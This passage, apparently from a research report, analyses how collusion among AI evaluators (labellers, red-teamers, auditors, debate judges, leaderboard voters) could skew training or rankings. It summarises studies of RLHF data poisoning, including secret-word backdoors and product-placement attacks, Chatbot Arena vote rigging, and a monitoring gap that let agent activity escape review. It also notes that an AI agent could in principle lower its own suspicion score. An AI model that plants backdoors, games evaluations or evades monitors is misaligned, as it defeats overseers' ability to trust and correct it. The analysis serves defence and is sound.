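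Labellers' use of AI is difficult to detect. According to an internal document, OpenAI's second-tier reviewers may not use AI detection software because it is unreliable, whereas Scale had recommended such a tool to its supervisors. Instead, they look for signs such as repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work, and judge the overall pattern. Under the same document, they may not tell labellers why they suspect AI, since that would help people hide it. The secrecy is understandable, but it gives someone who writes quickly and formally little chance to answer the accusation.

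Most of the documented abuse comes from people who want to get paid, or get paid more, and have little interest in what the model learns. The one clear exception is a contractor who had trained models for several AI companies and told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, to sabotage the training, and sometimes chose at random. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work, and doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were rating too.

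This is one anonymous person's account of acting alone. None of these investigations describes a confirmed case of labellers coordinating to change a model's behaviour, whereas ACM and ICLR both found people colluding in peer review. The difference may partly reflect what the reporters were looking for. They found spam, traded accounts and chatbot text, which leave visible traces. Labellers who had agreed to favour one kind of answer could do every task themselves, on time and under their own names, and they would look like people who shared an opinion.

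## Where could the assignment of AI evaluators be manipulated?

Someone who wants a model to recommend a particular product or pass a particular safety test needs friendly evaluators to judge the relevant items, just as an author in a collusion ring needs a friend to review their paper. A labeller who only wants to get paid doesn't much care which answers they judge.

The concern that AI evaluator assignments could be manipulated is based on an analogy with peer review. Reviewers have exploited weaknesses in how conferences assign papers, and AI evaluation has similar weaknesses, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used them to get assigned particular outputs.

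| In peer review | In AI evaluation | Evaluators most affected | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidding on a friend's paper | Choosing tasks or prompts | Labellers on open marketplaces, red-teamers | A worker saving effort, or an outsider who wants to influence a model |
| Doctoring a reviewer profile | Overstating expertise | Expert raters, red-teamers who apply to join | A worker seeking better pay, or an outsider |
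| Reviewing under false identities | Holding several accounts | Labellers recruited online | A worker seeking more pay, or an outsider |
| Reviewing each other's papers | Checking each other's work | People who both produce and check items | Workers seeking bonuses, or a labelling company protecting a contract |
| Learning reviewers' names | Learning who else is rating | Small groups of experts or judges | Workers saving effort, or an outsider offering bribes |
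| No close counterpart | Choosing one's own evaluators | Outside testers and auditors | A developer wanting a good result |

### Four labellers and one narrow subject

Suppose a developer needs 10,000 comparisons, 500 of which concern one medicine. It hires 200 labellers to do 50 comparisons each. Four of the labellers have secretly agreed to favour answers that recommend the medicine.

If the developer assigns comparisons at random, about 10 of the four labellers' 200 comparisons concern the medicine, which is 2% of the 500 labels on it. If they can choose their tasks, they can spend all 200 on the medicine and supply 40%. They still do only 2% of the work overall, so a manager who looked at workloads would see nothing odd. Under random assignment, reaching 40% would take 80 colluding labellers.

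Developers often collect several labels per comparison and follow the majority. If each label comes from one of the four with probability p, the chance that they supply at least two of three labels is 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table assumes that everyone's workload grows with the number of labels, so the four keep the same shares.

| | Random assignment | Free choice of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels on the medicine | 2% | 40% |
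| Chance of a majority among three labellers | 0.1% | 35% |
| Chance of a majority among five labellers | 0.008% | 32% |

The four would control fewer than one of the 500 comparisons on average under random assignment, but about 176 if they could choose their tasks. Paying for five labels instead of three would further reduce the already negligible risk under random assignment, but would hardly help when people choose their tasks.

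The four could also get a majority on more than 35% of the comparisons by planning which ones they label. With three labels per comparison, each of them labels 150 comparisons. If two of them label one set of 150 and the other two label a separate set of 150, they have a majority on 300 of the 500 comparisons, or 60%.

These figures for free choice are a worst case, since workers on open marketplaces usually pick a type of job, not individual items. Labellers who write their own prompts come closest to free choice. In the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr studied, a labeller could have written prompts about the medicine for every comparison they made.

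An outsider, such as the medicine's manufacturer, would gain most from this. Workers with no stake in the medicine also have a reason to choose their tasks, because short, easy ones pay better per hour. They would leave long, difficult comparisons to whoever had the least choice. Even with nobody trying to influence the model, its hardest training examples might get the least careful judges.

### Claimed expertise and extra accounts

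Matching items to experts narrows the pool of possible labellers, which helps anyone who gets into the pool dishonestly. Suppose the developer sends the comparisons about the medicine only to people with medical training, and 20 of the 200 labellers claim to have it. If the four colluders are among those 20, random assignment within the group gives them 20% of the labels on the medicine without their having to choose any tasks. If three people label each comparison, the colluders have a majority about 10% of the time. The former Scale manager's account suggests that claims of expertise sometimes go unchecked.

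Red-teamers may also have to describe their own abilities. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that researchers invited 405 people, mostly through a public announcement, to test an Anthropic safety system. Applicants described their experience and answered open-ended questions. An AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the highest scorers got in. This is a practical way to sort many applications, but it resembles the text matching that Hsieh and colleagues manipulated, because applicants write the text that the software scores. Someone could tailor an application to what a language model tends to score highly, or have one write it.

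One person with four accounts has the same influence as the four labellers in the example, without having to find or trust accomplices. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of research on online piecework, describes how someone can submit the same answers from several accounts and make the honest workers on the task look wrong. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) had already noted that colluding workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk could defeat majority voting.

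### Checking one another's work

Most labellers have no work of their own for a partner to judge, so they can't form a 2-cycle. The closest equivalent arises when some people write test questions and others check them.

*QuALITY* (2021), a collection of reading-comprehension questions, paid writers $12.50 per passage plus a $1.20 bonus for each good question. A question earned the bonus if most checkers agreed with the writer's answer, most found the question clear, and most people who saw the passage only briefly answered incorrectly. Writers earned $17.54 per passage on average, so more than a quarter of their pay depended on other people's answers. The bonus was a sensible way to reward hard but fair questions, but a writer who knew enough of the checkers could have asked them to approve a bad one.

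A similar project, *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022), paid workers $2 for each question they wrote and another $1 if it fooled an AI model. A writer could earn the bonus dishonestly by marking a wrong answer as correct. Five workers checked each question, which should expose the false answer unless most of them are colluding with the writer. Any worker who had passed a qualifying test could accept checking tasks. About 10% of these tasks had known answers, and the researchers disqualified workers who got fewer than 60% of them right. But a colluder could stay above that threshold by lying only about a friend's questions and answering the rest honestly.

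Some groups are so small that their members can hardly avoid checking colleagues' work. For *AgentCollabBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents work together, seven of the paper's authors wrote tasks and validated them without seeing who had written each one. When two validators disagreed, they discussed the task and dropped it if they could not agree. Hiding names helps, but a validator in a group of seven still knows that any task written by a person came from one of six colleagues.

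Labelling companies also have a motive to manipulate assignment, because they want to keep their clients. If a client checks a sample of the labels and the company can guess which ones, it could assign those items to its best labellers and the rest to its cheapest, without falsifying any labels.

Outsiders would struggle to notice if someone manipulated the assignment of evaluators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the data available to researchers often lacks detailed records of how companies route tasks to labellers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI had not disclosed its main sources of new human data or the instructions it gives them.

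### Knowing who else is rating

A reviewer who knows the other reviewers of a paper can lobby or threaten them. Labellers have less need to know one another, because they can coordinate their choices with a simple rule. If several labellers all follow a rule of choosing the longer chatbot answer, they can match one another every time without reading the answers. Honest labellers often disagree, so a company that measured quality by agreement might rank the cheats as its best workers.

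High agreement is poor evidence of collusion, however, just as bids between two specialists are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that labellers who work for the same company, under the same pressures, may also make the same mistakes. They illustrate the effect with a standard formula from survey research. If people work in groups of n and the correlation between answers within a group is ρ, the number of truly independent opinions is the number of people divided by

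1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the labellers provide only about 48 independent opinions. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF labellers, so the 0.1 is only an illustration. A developer who found that a company's labellers agreed suspiciously often would have to consider training, fatigue and shared instructions before concluding that they were colluding.

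Evaluators' names matter more when an outsider wants to bribe or intimidate them, as happened after the ICLR leak. The risk is greater for named experts and auditors than for labellers, because a briber would have to find the few labellers assigned the right items.

### Red-teamers and the people who choose them

Red-teamers often have more freedom than labellers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI lets testers explore freely when it is looking for new risks and gives them fixed subjects when it wants a more structured test. Freedom has clear benefits. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech feature discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice.

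A dishonest tester could abuse that freedom by keeping a serious flaw secret to use or sell later. This is harder to detect than a dishonest review. A reviewer has to submit a score that others can question, but an unreported flaw looks the same as one nobody found.

Rewards also influence what people look for. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays people who report certain kinds of safety flaw. One category covers text that hijacks a user's AI agent, and the attack has to work at least 50% of the time. A tester who expects to be paid only for attacks that meet that threshold has little reason to report one that works 40% of the time, although it could still do a lot of harm.

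The way a bounty divides its rewards creates further opportunities for manipulation. If everyone who reports the same flaw gets an equal share of a prize, one of five finders would get 20%, but could collect five of nine shares, or 56%, by adding four false accounts. Paying only the first person to report a flaw would make the extra accounts useless. It would also make other people's unpublished reports more valuable, so someone who screens reports could tip off a friend.

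The biggest difference from peer review is that a developer who controls the assignment of evaluators to its own model always has a stake in the result. Conference organisers sometimes have friends among the authors, but they rarely have a stake in most of the papers. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI decides who joins a red team and which version of the model they test, and its own staff usually make the first decisions about what to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's membership, instructions and tools can significantly influence what it finds.

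Some developers give up part of this control. *Imagen 3* (2024), a paper on Google's image generator, reports that the developers selected outside groups for their expertise but let them design their own tests.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes between evaluation by a developer's own staff, by its contractors, and by independent outsiders. But outsiders may still depend on the developer. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on their results. It also reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check for factual errors. Several assessors have published reports after this review.

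*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that this kind of payment rule is necessary but not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. It adds that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who evaluated a model.

Even if every assessor is honest, a developer could mislead the public by choosing which assessor's report to publish. Suppose a system has a serious flaw and each assessor has a 30% chance of missing it. If the developer hires one assessor and publishes the report, the public has a 30% chance of seeing a clean result. If it hires five and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. This assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent and that the developer can keep the other four reports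 private. There is no evidence that any developer has done this, but confidentiality agreements would make it hard to find out.

Developers can also choose when an evaluation takes place. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) study arrangements in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They note that developers who control the timing of these assessments may be more willing to arrange them when they expect favorable results.

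In the first such assessment, in March 2026, Anthropic hosted one person from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for three weeks. The two organisations made only tentative plans for a follow-up. The evaluator found several previously unknown weaknesses in how Anthropic monitored its AI agents. Evidently, a developer that chooses its own evaluator can still get an unwelcome report, at least when the evaluator has a reputation to protect.

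### Experts in small fields

Random assignment protects much less against collusion when few people are qualified. If a developer draws three evaluators at random from 200, the chance that two particular friends are both chosen is about 1 in 6,600. If only ten people have the right expertise, it is 1 in 15. Friends in such a small field are also likely to recognise each other's opinions, which makes anonymity unreliable.

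Conflicts of interest are also harder to avoid. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them, and that excluding all of these experts could leave too few auditors. Most experts surveyed in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) supported outside assessment, but several feared it could become a rubber stamp, and others doubted that evaluation firms knew enough about specialised dangers such as chemical and biological weapons.

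Some experts also choose their own test cases. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked specialists to try biological scenarios they had devised on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. They scored how much its advice would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI used the results in deciding whether to release the models. Experts can probably think of more realistic scenarios than the developer's staff can. But an expert who hoped for a job at the company could make the model appear harmless, even while scoring it honestly, by choosing scenarios in which it was likely to do badly.

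Expert raters may also resemble conference reviewers more closely than labellers do, because they have their own work to promote. A physician who grades medical answers may have published research in favour of one treatment, and a model that recommends it would be good for the physician's reputation. The physician doesn't need a pact with anyone to promote the treatment, only to receive the questions about it, and a developer that matches questions to expertise would send them.

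### Judges in debate experiments

Debate experiments come closest to reciprocal reviewing when the same people both argue and judge, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). In each debate, two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

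The same 19 people served as debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and one master's student. Anyone could therefore judge a colleague's debate on one story and have that colleague as a judge on another. Several features of the experiment made this hard to exploit:

- For each story, two or three people usually read it and debated, and the others judged.
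- The researchers assigned debaters to the correct or incorrect answer at random.
- Nobody judged more than one question about the same story.
- Participants did not see one another's names until they had filled in a feedback form.

The form also asked participants whether they knew or could guess who else had taken part. This was sensible because the group was small and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

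Michael and colleagues paid participants by the hour, whatever their results, but ranked them on leaderboards. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for the debater's answer. The judge's score was the same logarithm for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. On average, judges scored best by reporting what they believed.

A rule like this punishes large lies heavily but small ones very little. Take a judge who thinks that both answers are equally likely, but reports a higher probability for a friend's:

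| Reported probability of friend's answer | Friend's gain | Judge's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

If two people did each other this favour at 75%, and cared equally about their debating and judging scores, each would make a net gain of almost 0.4 points. There is no sign that anyone in the experiment did this, and a place on a leaderboard is a weak motive. The incentive would be stronger if a developer paid debaters for winning and also used them as judges.

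The researchers' own participation is a more realistic concern. They had an interest in the outcome, and judges could tell whether they were watching a debate or questioning a single adviser. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with one adviser. The difference was barely statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers accounted for differences between judges, so a few different judgments might have made it non-significant.

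Later experiments have mostly removed the opportunity to trade favours. Carro and colleagues had copies of an AI model do the arguing and gave each human participant one debate to judge, so nobody could return a favour. They also tested panels of three to seven judges. Weighted voting worked best for human judges, increasing accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But if a panel weights votes by each judge's stated confidence, a dishonest judge who claims 100% confidence can outvote two honest ones at 45% and 50%.

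Discussion within a panel could also help a dishonest judge. Carro and colleagues found that, in panels of similar judges, members in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. A colluder on such a panel might therefore persuade honest judges as well as cast a bad vote.

Judges can also leak answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used new questions for each experiment because human judges can't see the same question twice. One experiment collected 567 judgments on 32 questions, or about 18 per question. A judge who learned the right answer could have passed it on to later judges of the same question, which would have made debate look more effective than it was.

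### When software decides what people see

AI agents produce far more text and code than people can read, so developers use software to pick out the items that look suspicious and send them to a person. This software assigns evaluators, but unlike a conference, it can leave an item with no human evaluator.

Anyone who can influence the information the software uses might be able to keep people from seeing an item. The METR evaluator at Anthropic found a weakness of this kind. Charnock and colleagues write that the monitoring covered only activity with a particular label, so it missed all activity with a different label. The finding came from a test, not from a case of someone hiding real misconduct.

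Someone other than an evaluator could benefit from the manipulation, such as an employee who wants to avoid delays or, in principle, an AI agent whose own work the software is screening. Either would be trying to avoid scrutiny, and a low suspicion score would be enough, whereas reviewers who manipulate their text scores are trying to be assigned a particular paper.

People may also depend on AI to summarise what they can't read. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the website Hugging Face in 2026, they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even experienced, honest investigators could have missed something because the software did not show it to them.

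### Where the analogy fails

Members of a collusion ring trade favours, but most labellers have none to trade. Such a bargain can arise only among those who also write questions, submit flaws for a reward or argue in debates. An outsider who wanted to influence other labellers would usually have to pay them.

Two labellers are also rarely assigned the same comparison. If 200 labellers judge 10,000 comparisons, with three chosen at random for each, any two labellers would share only about 1.5 comparisons on average. They might share none, and they would have few chances to build trust or take revenge.

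It would also be hard to check whether labellers had kept to a pact. Colluding authors can read the reviews of their own papers, but labellers don't normally see one another's choices, and an outsider who had paid them wouldn't either. The outsider could ask for screenshots, but otherwise would have to wait for the finished model and guess whether the bribe had affected its behaviour. This should discourage bribery, though it would not stop one person who controls several accounts.

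In another respect, colluding labellers have an easier task than colluding reviewers. A reviewer must be assigned one particular paper. A reward model learns from all the comparisons together, so dishonest labels on many items can push it in the same direction even if the colluders never have a majority on any of them. In the example, choosing their tasks would let the four labellers supply 40% of the labels on the medicine, even with only one label per comparison. The harm depends on how strongly the model responds to altered labels.

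## How many coordinated raters would it take to change a model or a ranking?

Researchers have tested how strongly models respond to altered labels by changing a known share of the comparisons in a public dataset and training a model on the result. Most of the attacks that worked altered between 1% and 5% of the data. The number of people needed to do that depends on how much data each person supplies. About 20 workers produced 80% of the comparisons in Anthropic's early RLHF data, so two of them would, on average, have supplied more than 5%. NVIDIA's project had more than 6,400 labellers, so it would have taken about 320 average labellers to supply 5%.

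The most important caveat to these percentages is that the simulated attackers usually chose which comparisons to alter or wrote the prompts themselves.

### A secret word that defeats safety training

Rando and Tramèr simulated labellers who plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that only a secret word activates. The labellers add the word to their prompts and mark the more harmful of two answers as better. If this works, the model obeys harmful requests that contain the word but otherwise behaves safely.

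The experiments used about 42,500 of Anthropic's comparisons and Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers first tested whether the reward model still gave the safer answer a higher score. The table shows the results for the smaller model. "Random" means they altered randomly chosen comparisons, "most harmful" means they altered those with the clearest difference between a safe and a harmful answer, and "one topic" means they altered only conversations about a single subject, such as murder.

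| Share altered | Accuracy without the word (random) | With the word (random) | With the word (most harmful) | With the word (one topic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |

Altering 212 randomly chosen comparisons, or 0.5%, made the reward model prefer the harmful answer more often than not when the word was present. Its accuracy did not fall when the word was absent, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Choosing the comparisons carefully was not consistently more effective than choosing them at random. It did worse at 0.5%, better at 3% and about the same at 5%.

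The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the final model. At both sizes, this took about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. With 3%, the attack worked if the reinforcement learning stage ran twice as long, though less well than with 5%. It also worked with 3% if the attackers concentrated on murder, but the model then rarely misbehaved on other subjects. Labellers influence this stage only indirectly, through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates some dishonest labels because honest labellers disagree so often.

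### Longer answers and product placement

A labeller who can't write prompts can still try to change a model by choosing the wrong answer. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this by flipping 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write longer answers. Longer answers cost more because companies commonly charge by the token (a word or part of a word).

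They compared flips chosen for their effect with flips picked at random. The random flips also all favoured longer answers, because the researchers drew them only from comparisons that the shorter answer had won.

| | No flips | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the unaltered model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
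| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Choosing which labels to flip, instead of flipping them at random, roughly doubled the increase in length, from 16% to 36%. It also did less damage to safety, which would make the attack harder to notice. The difference was larger when the researchers tried to lengthen only answers to questions beginning with "How". Chosen flips produced a longer answer to 70% of these questions, compared with 46% for random flips. When only 1% of labels were flipped, choosing them had no clear advantage.

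The effect also depends on what the attackers want. When the same researchers chose 5% of the labels to favour exclamation marks, the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave their attackers more power by letting them add new comparisons instead of flipping labels. The new comparisons contained AI-written answers that promoted or criticised a target, such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. The researchers added 3,500 comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 from Reddit, and 2,000 to a dataset of 44,000 from Anthropic. They then trained FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, in three rounds. In each round, FLAN-T5 generated 32 answers to every prompt and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest.

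Baumgärtner and colleagues ran 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two attitudes (praise and criticism) and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the desired mentions became more common over the rounds and appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers at the end. By that measure, 18 attacks succeeded. In ten of the 12 attempts at promotion, at least 95% of the answers ended up praising the target. Criticism was harder to teach. In five of the 12 attempts, 3% or less of the answers criticized the target at the end.

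The additions to the Reddit data made up only 1% of the comparisons, but promotional answers also made up 5.1% of the examples that the model learned to imitate before the three rounds began. When the researchers used an untampered reward model to pick from the tampered model's answers, it chose few promotional ones until most of the answers were promotional. An attacker therefore gains a lot from reaching both stages of training. The most successful attacks would also be easy to catch, because a tester would notice a model that praises Coca-Cola in reply to nearly everything.

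### Doing it with fewer labels

Later studies look for the smallest number of flips that would be enough. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a reward model summarises each answer as a few thousand numbers, called features. If there are many more comparisons than features, different sets of flips can have the same effect on the reward model, and some of those sets are smaller than others.

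Researchers took the 5% attack from *RLHFPoison* and searched for a smaller set of flipped preference labels with the same effect. They tested that set on three models with up to 13 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Comparisons in dataset | Reduction in flips | Share of labels still flipped |
|---|---|---|
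| 3,820 | None | 5% |
| 73,907 | 8–13% | 4.3–4.6% |
| 160,800 | 20–30% | 3.5–4.0% |

On the largest dataset, the savings came with a weaker attack for all three models. For Phi-3.5-mini, which had the biggest saving, answers were 27% longer than normal instead of 55% longer. The method also assumes that the attacker knows the whole dataset and can flip any label in it.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) derives a lower bound on how many preference labels an attacker must flip to produce a chosen model under a simplified form of DPO. At that model, the honest labels still push training in another direction, with strength G. Flipping one label changes this push by a fixed amount of at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method, so the attacker needs at least G/(2β) flips.

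The true number can be much higher, because flips that push in different directions add up poorly. Let B be the strongest push that any single flip can give, and let μ measure how closely the directions of the two most similar flips match, from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (along the same line). An exact attack with K flips is impossible unless

K + μK(K − 1) ≥ (G/B)²

Suppose G is 20 times B. The attacker needs at least 20 flips if μ is 1, 59 if μ is 0.1, and 400 if μ is 0. A varied dataset can therefore be much harder to corrupt than a repetitive one of the same size.

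Yang and colleagues' experiments are less informative about how many flips a real attacker would need. The researchers flipped seven labels out of 50, or ten out of 401, and defined the target as the model those flips would produce. This tests whether their methods can recover a set of flips known to exist, but it doesn't show that ten flips could achieve a goal chosen in advance.

Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the number of comparisons attackers need to add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Percentages are therefore probably a better guide than absolute numbers, and a larger dataset takes more people to corrupt if each does the same amount of work. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites the same proof and proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of deliberate flips.

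### What the attackers were free to choose

The attackers in these experiments had different kinds of access, and assignment rules could take much of it away:

| Study | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | The prompt and the label |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Which labels to flip, from the whole dataset |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Both answers and the label, in added comparisons |
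| Kusaka and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Which labels to flip, with full knowledge of the data |

The random flips in *RLHFPoison* come closest to what colluding labellers could do under random assignment, which is to choose the longer answer in every comparison they receive. If honest labellers would have chosen the longer answer half the time anyway, the colluders would have to judge 10% of all comparisons to alter 5%.

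Colluders also couldn't make all of the most useful flips if their comparisons were assigned at random. Suppose those flips make up 5% of the dataset. Colluders who judge a random 10% of the comparisons could make only a tenth of those flips, or 0.5% of the dataset. To make them all, they would need to choose their own tasks or bribe someone who assigns the tasks.

The secret-word attack depends even more on access, because the word has to be in the prompt. Suppose one group writes prompts, another judges the answers, and colluders make up 5% of each. With random assignment, colluders would judge only 5% of the prompts written by colluders, so about 0.25% of all comparisons would have both the secret word and a dishonest label. That is half the smallest share in the table above, and honest labellers would judge the other 95% of prompts containing the word.

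By contrast, the four labellers in the earlier medicine example could devote all their work to one subject, but they supplied only 2% of the data, less than the 3% that Rando and Tramèr needed for a single topic. But making a model recommend a product may be easier than making it ignore its safety training, so 3% is not a safe threshold for every goal.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Coordinated raters can also target rankings. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It combines the votes into Bradley–Terry scores, which work like the rewards in RLHF, and ranks the models by score.

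This system resembles randomised assignment with anonymous authors. Visitors choose the prompt but not the models, and someone who wants to help a particular model isn't supposed to know when it has come up. But in practice, models are easy to recognise. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) studied 22 models and found that a simple program could usually identify a given model from the words in its answers with over 95% accuracy. Asking "Who are you?" also worked more than 90% of the time, but the site discards votes when an answer gives the model's name.

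Huang and colleagues then added dishonest votes to a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real ones. Their attacker voted only after recognising the chosen model:

| Change in rank | Votes the model already had | Dishonest votes | Pairs of answers viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 14,514 | 557 | 35,000 |
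| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

In the first row, the dishonest votes equal 3.5% of the votes that the model already had, but only 0.04% of all votes on the site. The attacker can concentrate them on one model because a visitor who gets a pair without that model can leave without voting and try again, whereas a conference reviewer who isn't assigned a friend's paper can't. Random selection therefore protects the leaderboard mainly by slowing the attacker down, because with 129 models and two in each pair, a given model appears about once in 65 pairs.

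The number of people needed depends on how many pairs each account can view. If the limit were 100 pairs a day, 45 people would need ten days to move the second-ranked model to first, as would one person with 45 accounts.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a model's ranking even by voting on matchups that don't include it. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival helps, whichever model the rival is facing. In the paper's simulation, 20,000 votes raised a model by about four places on average if the attacker voted dishonestly only when that model appeared, and by about ten if the attacker used every matchup.

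The attacker's ability to recognise the models still affects how many places a model gains. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the pairs, the better strategies gained four to six places, and the others at most three. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where a program had to recognise each one, the average gain was three to five places. The program recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers in sets that the researchers collected from the real site.

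### How the operators responded

Both groups warned Chatbot Arena in the summer or early autumn of 2024, before publishing, and ran their attacks only on copies of its data. The operators said in a note in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because some of the simulated attackers were hard to detect.

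The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and a system for spotting suspicious users. The operators worked with Huang and colleagues to add further defences, including logins and tests to check that visitors are human. Without any defences, an attacker's main cost was building the recognition program, at about $440.

One proposal was to ignore votes on prompts that someone had used before. Huang and colleagues estimated that each new prompt would cost an attacker $2.20 to prepare. The 696 votes in the table would then cost about $1,500 at one new prompt per vote, or $99,000 if each of the 45,000 pairs needed its own prompt. But Min and colleagues' program still raised rankings with prompts it had not trained on, so an attacker might avoid much of this expense.

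Screening for unusual voters caught attackers who voted at random whenever their chosen model was absent, but those who instead followed the public ranking were hard to tell from ordinary voters. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly inaccurate scores would expose this second group, but would also make the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record. Even under their strictest version, the best strategies raised a model six or seven places.

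The site has grown since then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than three million votes and 400 public models, or roughly 15,000 votes per model, compared with 26,000 in the simulations. The growth has therefore not necessarily made each model's position harder to change. The operators also explained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, a reply to a separate critique, that they show the best models more often. Someone trying to move one of those models would wait less time for it to appear, but the model would also collect honest votes faster.

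There is also more to gain from a high rank. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, and has sold evaluations to AI developers and other companies since September 2025. It has also added an alignment ranking, based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Arena accounts are free, so an attacker could get logins cheaply unless the site ties them to something scarcer, such as phone numbers.

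### From research models to commercial ones

The leaderboard studies used real votes and the site's scoring method, so the main uncertainty is how well the site's defences work. The training experiments are further from commercial practice, and none of their models has more than 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Baumgärtner and colleagues found that using a smaller reward model did not prevent their attack. But this range of sizes is too narrow to predict how such attacks would affect the largest commercial models.

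Developers also mix data from many sources, which dilutes dishonest labels. If a dataset with 5% dishonest labels makes up a tenth of the mixture, the overall share is 0.5%. Collecting several labels per comparison would dilute them further. With three randomly chosen labellers, colluders who supply 5% of the labels have a majority on only 0.7% of the comparisons.

Filtering is less certain to help. Wang, Wu and colleagues discarded the 5% of comparisons that fitted the reward model worst. The share of longer answers fell from 73% to 65%, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, presumably because the filter also removed useful honest labels. Commercial developers can use better checks that these experiments left out, such as entry tests and a second reviewer.

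The training experiments also used fixed datasets, whereas a developer may collect new comparisons as the model improves. Honest labellers would then see overlong answers or constant praise for Coca-Cola and could mark them down. They probably wouldn't discover a backdoor, because they wouldn't know the secret word. Repeated collection could also help attackers, who could adapt their prompts to the latest model.

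Commercial systems may also be more exposed than the experiments in one respect. Rando and Tramèr warn about developers who automatically train on feedback from a public chatbot. The chatbot's users write their own prompts, as the labellers in the secret-word attack did, and they can give feedback without passing an entry test.

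## Which defences carry over to AI evaluation?

Most of the training attacks depended on the attacker being free to choose comparisons or prompts. A developer can remove that freedom, often more easily than a conference could, because many labellers already accept whatever appears in their queue, and for everyday questions one qualified labeller can usually replace another. Other defences leave the assignment unchanged and limit the damage a dishonest label can do.

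The evidence for these defences is uneven, and little of it comes from human labellers who were actually colluding:

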